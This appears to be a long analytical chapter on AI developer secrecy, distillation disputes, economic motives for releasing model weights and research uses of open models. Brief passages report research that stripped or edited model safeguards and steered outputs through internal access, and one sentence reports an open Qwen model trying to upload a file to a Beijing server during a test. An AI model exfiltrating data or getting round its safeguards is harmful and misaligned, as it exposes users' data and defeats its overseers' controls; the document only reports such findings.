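As these projects grew, some of the largest developers began to publish less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its architecture and the mix of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 disclosed little more than that the model was a transformer, and cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was delaying "strategic" generative AI papers by six months.

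The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which may be partly because the researchers revised their criteria and added companies. The differences between companies are more informative. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal.

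Developers have also begun to hide more of what their models produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's model, Claude, now gives a summary of its reasoning, which makes copied conversations less useful for training other models. The change leaves outside researchers with less to study.

The commercial argument for secrecy is an old one about spillovers: a company has less reason to fund research if its competitors can use the results. The safety argument is that some methods could help people build dangerous systems or defeat a model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw a method after publication.

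Blankvoort argues that when developers obscure their key techniques, other researchers cannot tell what caused an improvement. They may waste months on the wrong explanation or repeat others' work. Secrecy also makes a company's claims harder to check, and it may not last long. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results on mathematics tests, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

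Safety is a persuasive reason to withhold particular techniques, such as a new way to remove safeguards, but it does not explain the overall pattern of secrecy. According to the transparency index, developers disclose especially little about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Keeping the effects secret does not make anyone safer. Competition more likely explains most of what companies withhold, since a lead of even a few months can be worth a lot.

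### Distillation without permission

A developer can keep its papers and code private, but it cannot sell access to a model without letting customers see the answers. Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use it to copy a good part of a model's ability without getting the weights or the code. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable for this training. The competitor can also have the model write practice problems, or grade another model's answers to supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

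In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The company does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid such distillation. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

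By September the accusations covered seven laboratories and many more exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their models' work, and saved the exchanges for training. If so, those customers' confidential data went to an American company without their knowledge.

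Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the launch. That looks much more like an organised effort than ordinary use, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind this claim.

The same month, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither was on sale until later that year. The agencies may have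 meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1 came out in January 2025 and cannot have been distilled from either. They also list one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models among those that Moonshot distilled, though its Apache 2.0 licence does not forbid distillation.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling reviewers for Nature that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model, like most others, had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the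 web.

The Chinese government has been more outspoken. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called the practice widespread in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September it called the accusations groundless and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The comparison only partly helps China's case, because distilling an open-weight model within the terms of its licence is different from using false identities to get into a service that excludes you. But it does show that distillation is normal and that the dispute is really about permission.

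No court has settled when distillation is legal. According to Caixin Global (2026), technology companies have lobbied governments instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough.

It is also unproven how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, as saying that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach the American frontier with far less computing power. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. That makes a large benefit plausible, but measuring it would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without the copied answers, which only its developer could do. Distillation also does not fully explain the Chinese laboratories' progress, since DeepSeek developed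 GRPO itself and laboratories elsewhere, including Meta, adopted it.

### Can AI replace outside partners?

Distillation turns a model into a source of knowledge for other organisations, and companies in many industries now use AI for work they once did with outside partners. Holgersson and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI can enhance, enable or replace open innovation:

- **Enhance:** AI improves an existing practice. A company that receives thousands of suggestions from the public can use AI to discard the weak ones, although people are still better at choosing the best.
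- **Enable:** AI makes a new kind of collaboration possible. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared diagnostic model by exchanging updates to its weights, while their patient records stay where they are.
- **Replace:** AI does the work of the outside partner. A company generates ideas with a model instead of holding a contest.

The first two claims are fairly safe because each needs only a few working examples, but "replace" is a stronger claim. For idea generation, Holgersson and colleagues relied on research in which people rated AI's ideas as more creative than those of laypeople and creative professionals. A later experiment, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang at Stanford in 2025, showed why such ratings can mislead. They had 43 researchers carry out ideas for AI research projects, some from experts and some from a language model. Once reviewers saw the results, their ratings of the model's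 ideas fell much more than their ratings of the experts' ideas. This erased the lead that similar AI ideas had held when reviewers judged only written proposals. Models have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it is still a good reason to judge ideas by their results.

Holgersson and colleagues also expected synthetic data, artificial data that resembles real data, to reduce the need for partners. For example, a car maker can simulate rare accidents instead of pooling driving records with other firms. The distillation dispute suggests otherwise for AI developers. If the allegations are true, laboratories went to great trouble to get better synthetic data from a competitor's model. They avoided negotiating a partnership but depended on outside knowledge as much as ever. Members of the Nemotron Coalition, many of which build models themselves,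 still expect to gain from each other's data and tests.

Holgersson and colleagues wrote that AI "replaces or significantly reshapes" open innovation, and these cases fit "reshapes" better than "replaces". They also considered hybrids of AI and human collaboration the likely outcome. A direct test would compare how many contests and partnerships firms still run when they generate ideas with AI with how many similar firms run when they do not.

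## Why companies give models away

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets its competitors use the result for free. Open-source software raised the same question earlier. In 2006 the management scholars Joel West and Scott Gallagher studied why firms paid programmers to write code that rivals could copy, and they found four strategies. Some firms pooled their research on software they all needed. Some gave away technology they could not sell, to keep it in use and earn money from related products. Others combined free software with something they charged for. Video-game companies relied on their customers, who made new levels and characters that kept a game selling.

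All four have counterparts in AI. For example, the Nemotron Coalition pools research, and people who fine-tune a released model help its developer in roughly the way players helped the game companies. But AI companies also have motives that depend on who is ahead, which explain much of what they did in 2026.

### What a company can gain

The most familiar motive is to sell complements, products that sell better when another product is cheap or free. Anyone who runs a model needs chips, so free models help Nvidia. Many people rent those chips from cloud companies, which benefit too. According to *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Alibaba used to charge developers who ran its Qwen models on its cloud, while those with their own data centres mostly paid nothing. Meta's complements are its apps. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2023 that he wanted to build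 generative AI into "every single one of our products".

The weakness of this strategy is that people who use the model don't have to buy the complementary product from the company that released it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside companies that sell access to the model and chips from four manufacturers that can run it. If a company has only a small share of the market for the complementary product, releasing a model will therefore mostly increase other companies' sales.

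A free model also limits what the leader can charge for a similar one. Releasing a model costs a company little if it earns its money elsewhere, and can keep it from depending on a competitor. Zuckerberg gave avoiding such dependence as a reason for opening Llama in 2024, when he complained about Apple's control over Meta's phone apps. Free models seem to have had only a modest effect on frontier prices so far. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), a million output tokens (words or fragments of words) cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $50 from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic could still charge 57 times DeepSeek's price, presumably because its customers did not consider the two models substitutes.

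Outsiders may also improve the model for free. They write faster software to run it, report faults and publish fine-tuning methods, which the developer can use in the next version. Meanwhile, customers and future employees learn to work with the company's models instead of a rival's. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examined whether outside work increased after Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, comparing the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of 4,800 programmers outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40–140% relative to the other group's, depending on the method and period. Llama may not have caused all of the increase, because the researchers' activity was already rising before the release and chatbots were booming in early 2023. More activity also doesn't necessarily help Meta.

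Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how much the developer benefits. They matched 62 models with their successors and found that when 100 more outside developers built on a model, the next version tended to score about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is imprecise. A company with a popular model may also improve the next one for other reasons, such as having more money.

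A widely used model can set a standard. Programmers build tools around it, and the company's later models work with those tools from the first day. Rivals benefit too if they adopt the same format. Llama.cpp, a program that a volunteer wrote to run Meta's first Llama on ordinary computers, now runs models from many of Meta's competitors.

Open release can help companies hire researchers, who like to get public credit for their work. The economist Scott Stern found in 2004 that employers that let biologists publish offered them lower pay, which suggests that biologists valued the freedom to publish. It is less clear whether AI researchers would accept lower pay for the same freedom, given how much secretive laboratories pay them.

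Trust matters most to a late entrant. A bank has little reason to send confidential documents to an unknown start-up, particularly one in a country whose government it distrusts. If the start-up publishes its weights, the bank can test the model, run it on its own machines, and keep a working copy if the start-up fails. Published weights also let outsiders find problems. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian competitor, said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

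### Giving away a part

A company can get some of these gains without giving everything away. The economist Joachim Henkel described this practice, selective revealing, in a 2006 study of embedded Linux, a form of the free operating system that manufacturers put inside devices such as routers. The Linux licence requires manufacturers to give their source code to customers who receive the software, but not to the public. The firms Henkel surveyed still published about half of the code they had written. They tended to reveal general-purpose code, which outsiders could help maintain, and withhold code that set their products apart.

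A firm can publish some pieces of its code and keep others, but a model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so a developer cannot easily cut out the valuable part and release the rest. AI companies more often release a whole model that is worth less to them. They may release a small model and keep the large one, wait until a newer model has replaced the one they release, or remove a feature. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handled only text, although Alibaba had introduced the model as able to interpret images too. Companies can also publish the weights but reserve the right to charge other companies that sell access to them.

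### A worked example

Release makes business sense if

added profit from complements + value of outside improvements > lost profit from access + cost of helping rivals

A hypothetical cloud company has just trained a model. The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars of profit over the model's useful life.

| | The model trails the leader | The model takes the lead | Rivals have caught up |
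|---|---|---|---|
| **Added profit from complements** | 60 | 120 | 70 |
| **Value of outside improvements** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Lost profit from access** | 30 | 300 | 35 |
| **Cost of helping rivals** | 25 | 150 | 20 |
| **Net effect of release** | +25 | −310 | +35 |

While a company's model trails its competitors, few customers would pay much for access to it. By publishing the weights, the company would give up $30 million in access fees and gain more than that from its cloud business. If the company took the lead, customers would have no close substitute and would pay a high price for access. Publishing the weights would then let other cloud companies sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and let rivals study and build on the best model available. The added cloud sales would double, but the losses would grow much faster.

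Once rivals have equally good models, a company loses most of its profit from selling access whether or not it releases the weights, so releasing them is in its interest again. A company can therefore release one model, withhold its successor, and release that successor later without changing its reasoning.

The table omits the cost of training because the company has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to release the model. If a model cost $200 million to train, releasing it can be worth $25 million more than keeping it secret, and the company can still lose money on it overall.

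### A game between a developer and a specialist

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents part of this reasoning as a game with two players. A "generalist" has a general-purpose model with performance α₀. A "specialist" fine-tunes it for a field such as law, raising its performance to α₁. Revenue from the finished product equals α₁. Openness, ω, runs from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions).

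The game proceeds in this order:

1. A regulator sets a threshold θ. A generalist whose openness falls below it must pay a penalty p, such as the cost of paperwork from which open models are exempt.
2. The two players bargain over δ, which determines the generalist's share of the revenue. Openness weakens the generalist's claim, so it actually receives δ(1 − ω).
3. The generalist chooses ω.
4. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it.

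To solve the game, Qiu and colleagues work backwards from the last move. If the specialist adopts the model, its best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

where c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. More openness makes fine-tuning cheaper and leaves the specialist more of the revenue, so as long as running costs are low it improves the model more. The size of the improvement does not depend on α₀. With c at 0.01, a fully open release adds 0.495 to the performance of any model. A model that starts at 0.1 becomes almost six times better, while one that starts at 5 improves by only a tenth.

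The generalist anticipates this and compares its payoff at each level of openness:

payoff = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − penalty

The first term is the generalist's income. As openness rises, the generalist gives up its share of sales for a usually smaller reputational benefit, ε. The next two terms are the costs of preparing the release and hosting the model. The penalty applies only if ω is below θ. A generalist with a strong model earns plenty without the specialist's help, so it keeps the model closed. If the model is weak, the generalist may open it partway, because the specialist's improvements can bring in more than the generalist gives up.

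An openness rule changes the generalist's choice only if the penalty is large enough. Setting the payoff from a closed model equal to the payoff from one that just meets the threshold gives the minimum:

p = θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀]

The penalty needed to make the generalist open its model rises with the threshold and with the model's performance. A fine that is enough to make it open a weak model may not be enough for a strong one, and the generalist will then pay the fine and keep the model closed. The specialist may be worse off too, because the bargain shifts in the generalist's favour. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model.

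When the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both players. With α₀ and ε at 0.1, c at 0.01 and no rule, the generalist keeps the model almost closed and earns 0.047, while the specialist earns 0.049. If a rule requires the model to be half open (ω = 0.5) and the bargain moves δ to 1, their payoffs rise to 0.072 and 0.080. The players do not reach this outcome on their own because they would split the revenue about evenly, which would leave the generalist with only 0.034 if it opened the model halfway.

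For a stronger model, with α₀ at 1, Qiu and colleagues describe a rule's effect as a transfer from the generalist to the specialist, but the generalist can lose much more than the specialist gains. At the same openness and split as before, the generalist's payoff falls from 0.49 to 0.11, while the specialist's rises only from 0.49 to 0.53. Much of the loss comes from the assumed cost of preparing a release, α₀ω, which is high for a good model. A regulator would want to know the real cost before relying on this result.

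The game also leaves out two of the motives described above. It has only one generalist, so nobody can release a model to weaken a leader. It has no separate term for sales of chips or cloud services, which would have to count as part of ε. The game therefore describes a laboratory that depends on access fees better than it describes Nvidia, which sells chips.

### Which organisations open their models

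Habibi tested similar ideas on 86 language models from a list kept at Stanford. Habibi took each model's reported or estimated score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and subtracted the score of the best open model available at the time of its release. The study then estimated how this lead and the type of developer related to the probability of an open release.

When a model's lead was 10 points larger, the model was 10–11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit developers were 14–18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to open a model of similar quality. But the Big Tech companies in the data (Google, Meta and Microsoft) were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers. A Big Tech model was therefore about as likely to be open as one from a university or a non-profit.

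A model's score made almost no difference once the study accounted for the model's lead. In the game, a strong model stays closed however good the free alternatives are. Given this finding, performance in the game makes more sense as a measure of how far the model is ahead.

Habibi attributes the Big Tech result to the range of products in which these companies can use a model. A small firm with few products gains little from outside improvements and prefers to sell access. A firm that owned nearly every use of language models could improve them with its own resources. Companies between these extremes gain the most from openness, and Habibi's patent data suggest that even the largest companies are among them. IBM filed the most patent applications involving text generation, but they covered no more than a quarter of the technical categories in which such applications appeared.

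The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three companies, and Meta's enthusiasm for open models at the time could account for much of the difference. The data also predate the rise of the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These companies have few products of their own, so under this theory they should have sold access and kept their weights private, but they became some of the best-known open developers in the world.

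### Nvidia, OpenAI and the Chinese start-ups

Nvidia earns most of its revenue from data-centre chips and very little from access to models, so it loses almost nothing by releasing its models. Free models also create smaller customers that don't design their own chips, as Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, do. A rival that improves on one of Nvidia's Nemotron models will probably still train the new version on Nvidia hardware.

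OpenAI has far more to lose from releasing weights because it sells access to its models. Its release of gpt-oss in August 2025 was a clear example of selective revealing. OpenAI chose to release models weaker than the ones it charged most for, and it launched its new flagship, GPT-5, two days later. Companies that had to keep their data in-house could now use an OpenAI model instead of a Chinese one, and few paying customers had a reason to leave.

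The most likely reason DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of their leading models is that few Western companies would have trusted an unknown Chinese service with their data. The start-ups therefore gave up little revenue from selling access when they let those companies run the models themselves. The Chinese government also encourages open release. Moonshot gained some prominent users. According to Fortune, Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 coding agent, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model of its own.

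Once a start-up is well known, trust is worth less to it and lost revenue matters more. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which calls for separate agreements with large hosting companies, fits this pattern. The technology newsletter Interconnected considers Moonshot's search for revenue understandable because the model was expensive to train and the company may soon go public.

### Meta's partial return

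Meta kept the first Muse Spark models, the successors to Llama 4, closed. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. He warned that control of superintelligence by a few people, companies or governments would leave everyone else worse off, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Three weeks later it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

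Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, under a licence that limits commercial use, and said it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models". But days earlier it had introduced a better model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open was probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and it was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download.

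Much as in the worked example, Meta withheld the model that had few equals and released one that customers could replace with a better free alternative. In 2024 Meta said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", but it now offers developers its own API, so publishing its best weights would cost it more than it once did. Zuckerberg may well believe what he wrote about concentrated power, but his essay is a poor guide to which models Meta will release.

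### Why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and sold it only through its own services. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that the company promised to release smaller models in the series soon.

Stan contrasts the decision with "earlier Qwen flagships", but only one of the Max models had ever been open. Alibaba had kept its top models closed since late 2025, including, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted, Qwen3.7-Max. It opened Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, a move that Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* called a change of business strategy. Three months later, Alibaba went back to keeping its top models closed.

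A large lead in quality does not explain this well. Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

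The model's lower running cost better explains why Alibaba didn't publish the weights. Alibaba redesigned the architecture so that the model uses 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights for each token, down from 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max. On the company's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If Alibaba had published the weights, other cloud companies could have used the cheaper design to undercut it.

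Cloud hosting is difficult to use as a complement to an open model because hosting the model is almost the same business as selling access to it, and any competitor with enough chips can do it once the weights are public. Alibaba first responded by seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described the plan shortly before the release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights. Withholding the Qwen4-Max weights solves the problem more completely because other companies cannot host the model at all.

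Alibaba's smaller models can attract developers. The company counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 derivative models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Any of those developers who later want a stronger model from the same family will have to buy access from Alibaba.

### Can open release pay for frontier training?

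Jamison and Yu tried to estimate whether openness pays for itself. They used monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on how many developers built on each of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They concluded that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs. The rest of the return had to come later, mainly from better future models that attract more users.

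The costs here come from being open, such as helping rivals and giving up sales, and exclude the full cost of training. Jamison and Yu could not observe these costs directly, so they chose values that made the companies' actual decisions look profitable and then calculated how much of the profit had to come from the future. If Meta or DeepSeek had misjudged the benefits, this method would have counted the mistake as long-term value. The study shows what companies would need to believe for their releases to make sense, but not whether the releases were profitable.

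Moonshot's finances suggest that an open developer may be far from covering its costs. It raised $2 billion in May 2026, when its annual recurring revenue was reported as just over $200 million. Investors were evidently funding much of its work in the hope of later profits. Revenue sharing could help, as 凤凰网 reports that Moonshot receives up to 30% of a hosting company's sales. Even at 30%, hosts would have to sell about $670 million of access to Kimi models for Moonshot to receive another $200 million.

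Collecting the money may also be difficult. Lambert says almost nobody obeys clauses requiring products to display a model's name, and he expects many companies to ignore other parts of Meta's licence. Large hosting companies are easier to find and sue than small ones, which may be why developers direct their revenue clauses at them. Interconnected points to a further risk for Moonshot, which began asking American hosts for payment just as the US government was considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models.

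Companies with large complementary businesses can afford to lose money on their models for much longer. Nvidia can treat training costs as a marketing expense, and Meta can cover them with advertising revenue. But Meta and Alibaba, which have two of the largest such businesses in the industry, both withheld their best models in the autumn of 2026. This suggests that complementary businesses alone don't justify giving away a frontier model. Open release can probably help pay for models some way behind the frontier, where companies have less revenue from selling access to lose. At the frontier, it still seems to depend on investors' patience or profits from another business.

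## What outsiders gain from open weights

An open release gives outsiders a working model they did not have to train, whether or not the developer profits from it. Supporters say this helps research, spreads the use of AI, lowers prices and gives people control over tools they depend on. Some add that it keeps a few companies from becoming too powerful. The evidence is strongest for the claim about research and weakest for the claim about corporate power.

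### Research that needs the weights

Anyone can send questions to a closed model and study its answers, but a researcher needs the weights to see what happens inside a model or to change it in a way its developer doesn't sell. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how published work uses this access.

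The researchers chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, mainly for their popularity and test scores. They searched a database of scholarly articles for papers that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. Of 516 different papers, they kept 242 that did something an ordinary API would not have allowed. (The study usually reports 258, which counts some papers more than once.) Many of these papers used the weights in several ways.

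| Use | What researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning** | Train the model further for a particular task | 67% |
| **Examination** | Study its weights and internal calculations | 27% |
| **Compression** | Shrink it so that it runs on cheaper hardware | 27% |
| **Modification** | Change it in other ways, for example so that it can handle longer texts | 16% |
| **Continued pretraining** | Add broad knowledge, such as another language, from a very large body of text | 8% |
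| **Combination** | Merge models, or join a language model to one that interprets images | 8% |
| **Hardware benchmarking** | Measure how well it runs on particular chips | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 did so by sending the model text and studying its replies. The reviewers had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model through its developer's service.

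Some of the clearest examples of research that requires access to weights come from safety and from interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. A team in Singapore identified the layers (successive stages of calculation) in Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered most for refusing harmful requests. It then edited those layers so that the models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards but performed just as well on ordinary requests. Another team found that a minor edit to a single layer could make a model give unethical answers about biotechnology or finance. A third used knowledge of a model's internals to create images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time.

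Other safety work doesn't need weights. One team weakened the safeguards of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 with a handful of training examples, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5. But researchers who rely on such services have little control over them. While the CSET study was under way, OpenAI cut the amount of data that customers could upload for fine-tuning from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it.

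The CSET study is good evidence of the range of research that open weights allow, but it doesn't measure how much science gains from them. Miller and colleagues left out papers in which researchers only queried an open model, so their sample cannot show what share of researchers needed the weights. Developers of closed models could also give researchers much deeper access without publishing the weights, though Miller and colleagues think companies limit access to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

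Most of the models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, which is a further problem for safety research. Findings about refusals in a small model from 2023 may not apply to the most capable models of 2026, which worry people most. Much larger open models have come out since, but fewer universities can afford to run them.

### Research activity after Llama

Habibi came closer to measuring a gain in the study of GitHub activity around the release of the first Llama. For each person and week, Habibi calculated

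relative change = (contributions that week − weekly average before the release) / weekly average before the release

This figure rose more among language-model researchers than among programmers outside AI, and the 40–140% increase mentioned earlier is the range of estimates for that difference. In the main estimate, the difference was 120 percentage points overall, 135 for academics and 89 for industry researchers. Activity fell in the week of the release, probably because people were trying out the new model, then rose for five or six weeks and levelled off.

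The increase could also be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI launched 18 days after Llama. Habibi repeated the comparison with daily data that ended just before GPT-4's launch and still found an increase, though a smaller one. This does not rule out an effect from the wider chatbot boom, and Habibi had no record of which researchers had used Llama.

The percentages may make the effect look larger than it was. Going from one contribution a week to three is a 200% increase. The researchers made about 0.8 more contributions per person per week, and a contribution can be as small as a corrected typo. Llama probably set off a burst of programming, especially at universities, but the contribution counts are weaker evidence that it led to more discoveries.

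### Downloads and derivative models

People outside research also adapt open models to purposes the developer never considered, and they often publish the results. *Open AI in the Wild*, the study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, describes a member who fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained versions with up to 30 billion weights, and compressed them so more people could run them.

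Nobody keeps a register of such uses, so researchers mostly count downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the site's full records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. Their main rankings exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

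Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Over the whole period, however, American developers had 27.5% and Chinese developers had 6.3%.

Both countries' recent shares look small because more than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or from international and online groups. Many of these models only repackage other developers' work. The largest source that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community account that offers well-known models in formats suited to home computers. Downloads of Qwen models from that account did not count towards China's share.

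The same project's public dashboard gives a very different result. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used it to calculate that Chinese models had over 45% of downloads in 2025, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported similar figures from the project. Longpre and colleagues had warned that the dashboard's results would be "slightly different" because its public data are less precise, but the difference is much larger than that. The dashboard may also credit repackaged models to their original developers, which would explain why individuals have a much smaller share in The Decoder's figures.

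Newer counts also put China well ahead. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models, excluding other kinds, such as image generators. Among these, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and by March 2026 had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

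| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longpre and colleagues** | Models created in the year to August 2025, without repeat downloads | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| **The Decoder** | Popular new models in 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| **Hugging Face** | Downloads in the year to spring 2026 | 41% | Lower, exact share not stated |
| **Lambert and Brand** | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

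Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of China's lead. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 by August, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Fortune (2026) reports 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion includes downloads from other websites, such as ModelScope, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Fortune describes Alibaba's figure as a six-month total and CCPIT describes it as cumulative, so the period it covers is unclear.

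Qwen also leads in derivative models. Hugging Face counts 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims about twice as many for Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

A download shows only that a person or a program requested the model's file. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download a tiny Meta model from 2022 that few people use for anything else. But a bank can download a model once and use it to serve thousands of employees.

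About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, partly because small models are convenient for tests. Lambert and Brand therefore also compared each model with others of similar size and age. By that measure, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than expected. American developers have a stronger position among large models than in the overall download totals.

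Derivatives are somewhat better evidence of use, because somebody had to make and upload each one, but many are spam or conversions to another file format. Neither count measures whether people were better off with an open model than with a closed one.

### Prices and use

Open weights can lower prices because many companies can sell access to the same model. In 2025, 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use hundreds of models through one account. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 there.

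In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied prices and use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost 84% less per token on average than closed models and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Yet they handled only about 20% of tokens and brought in 4% of revenue.

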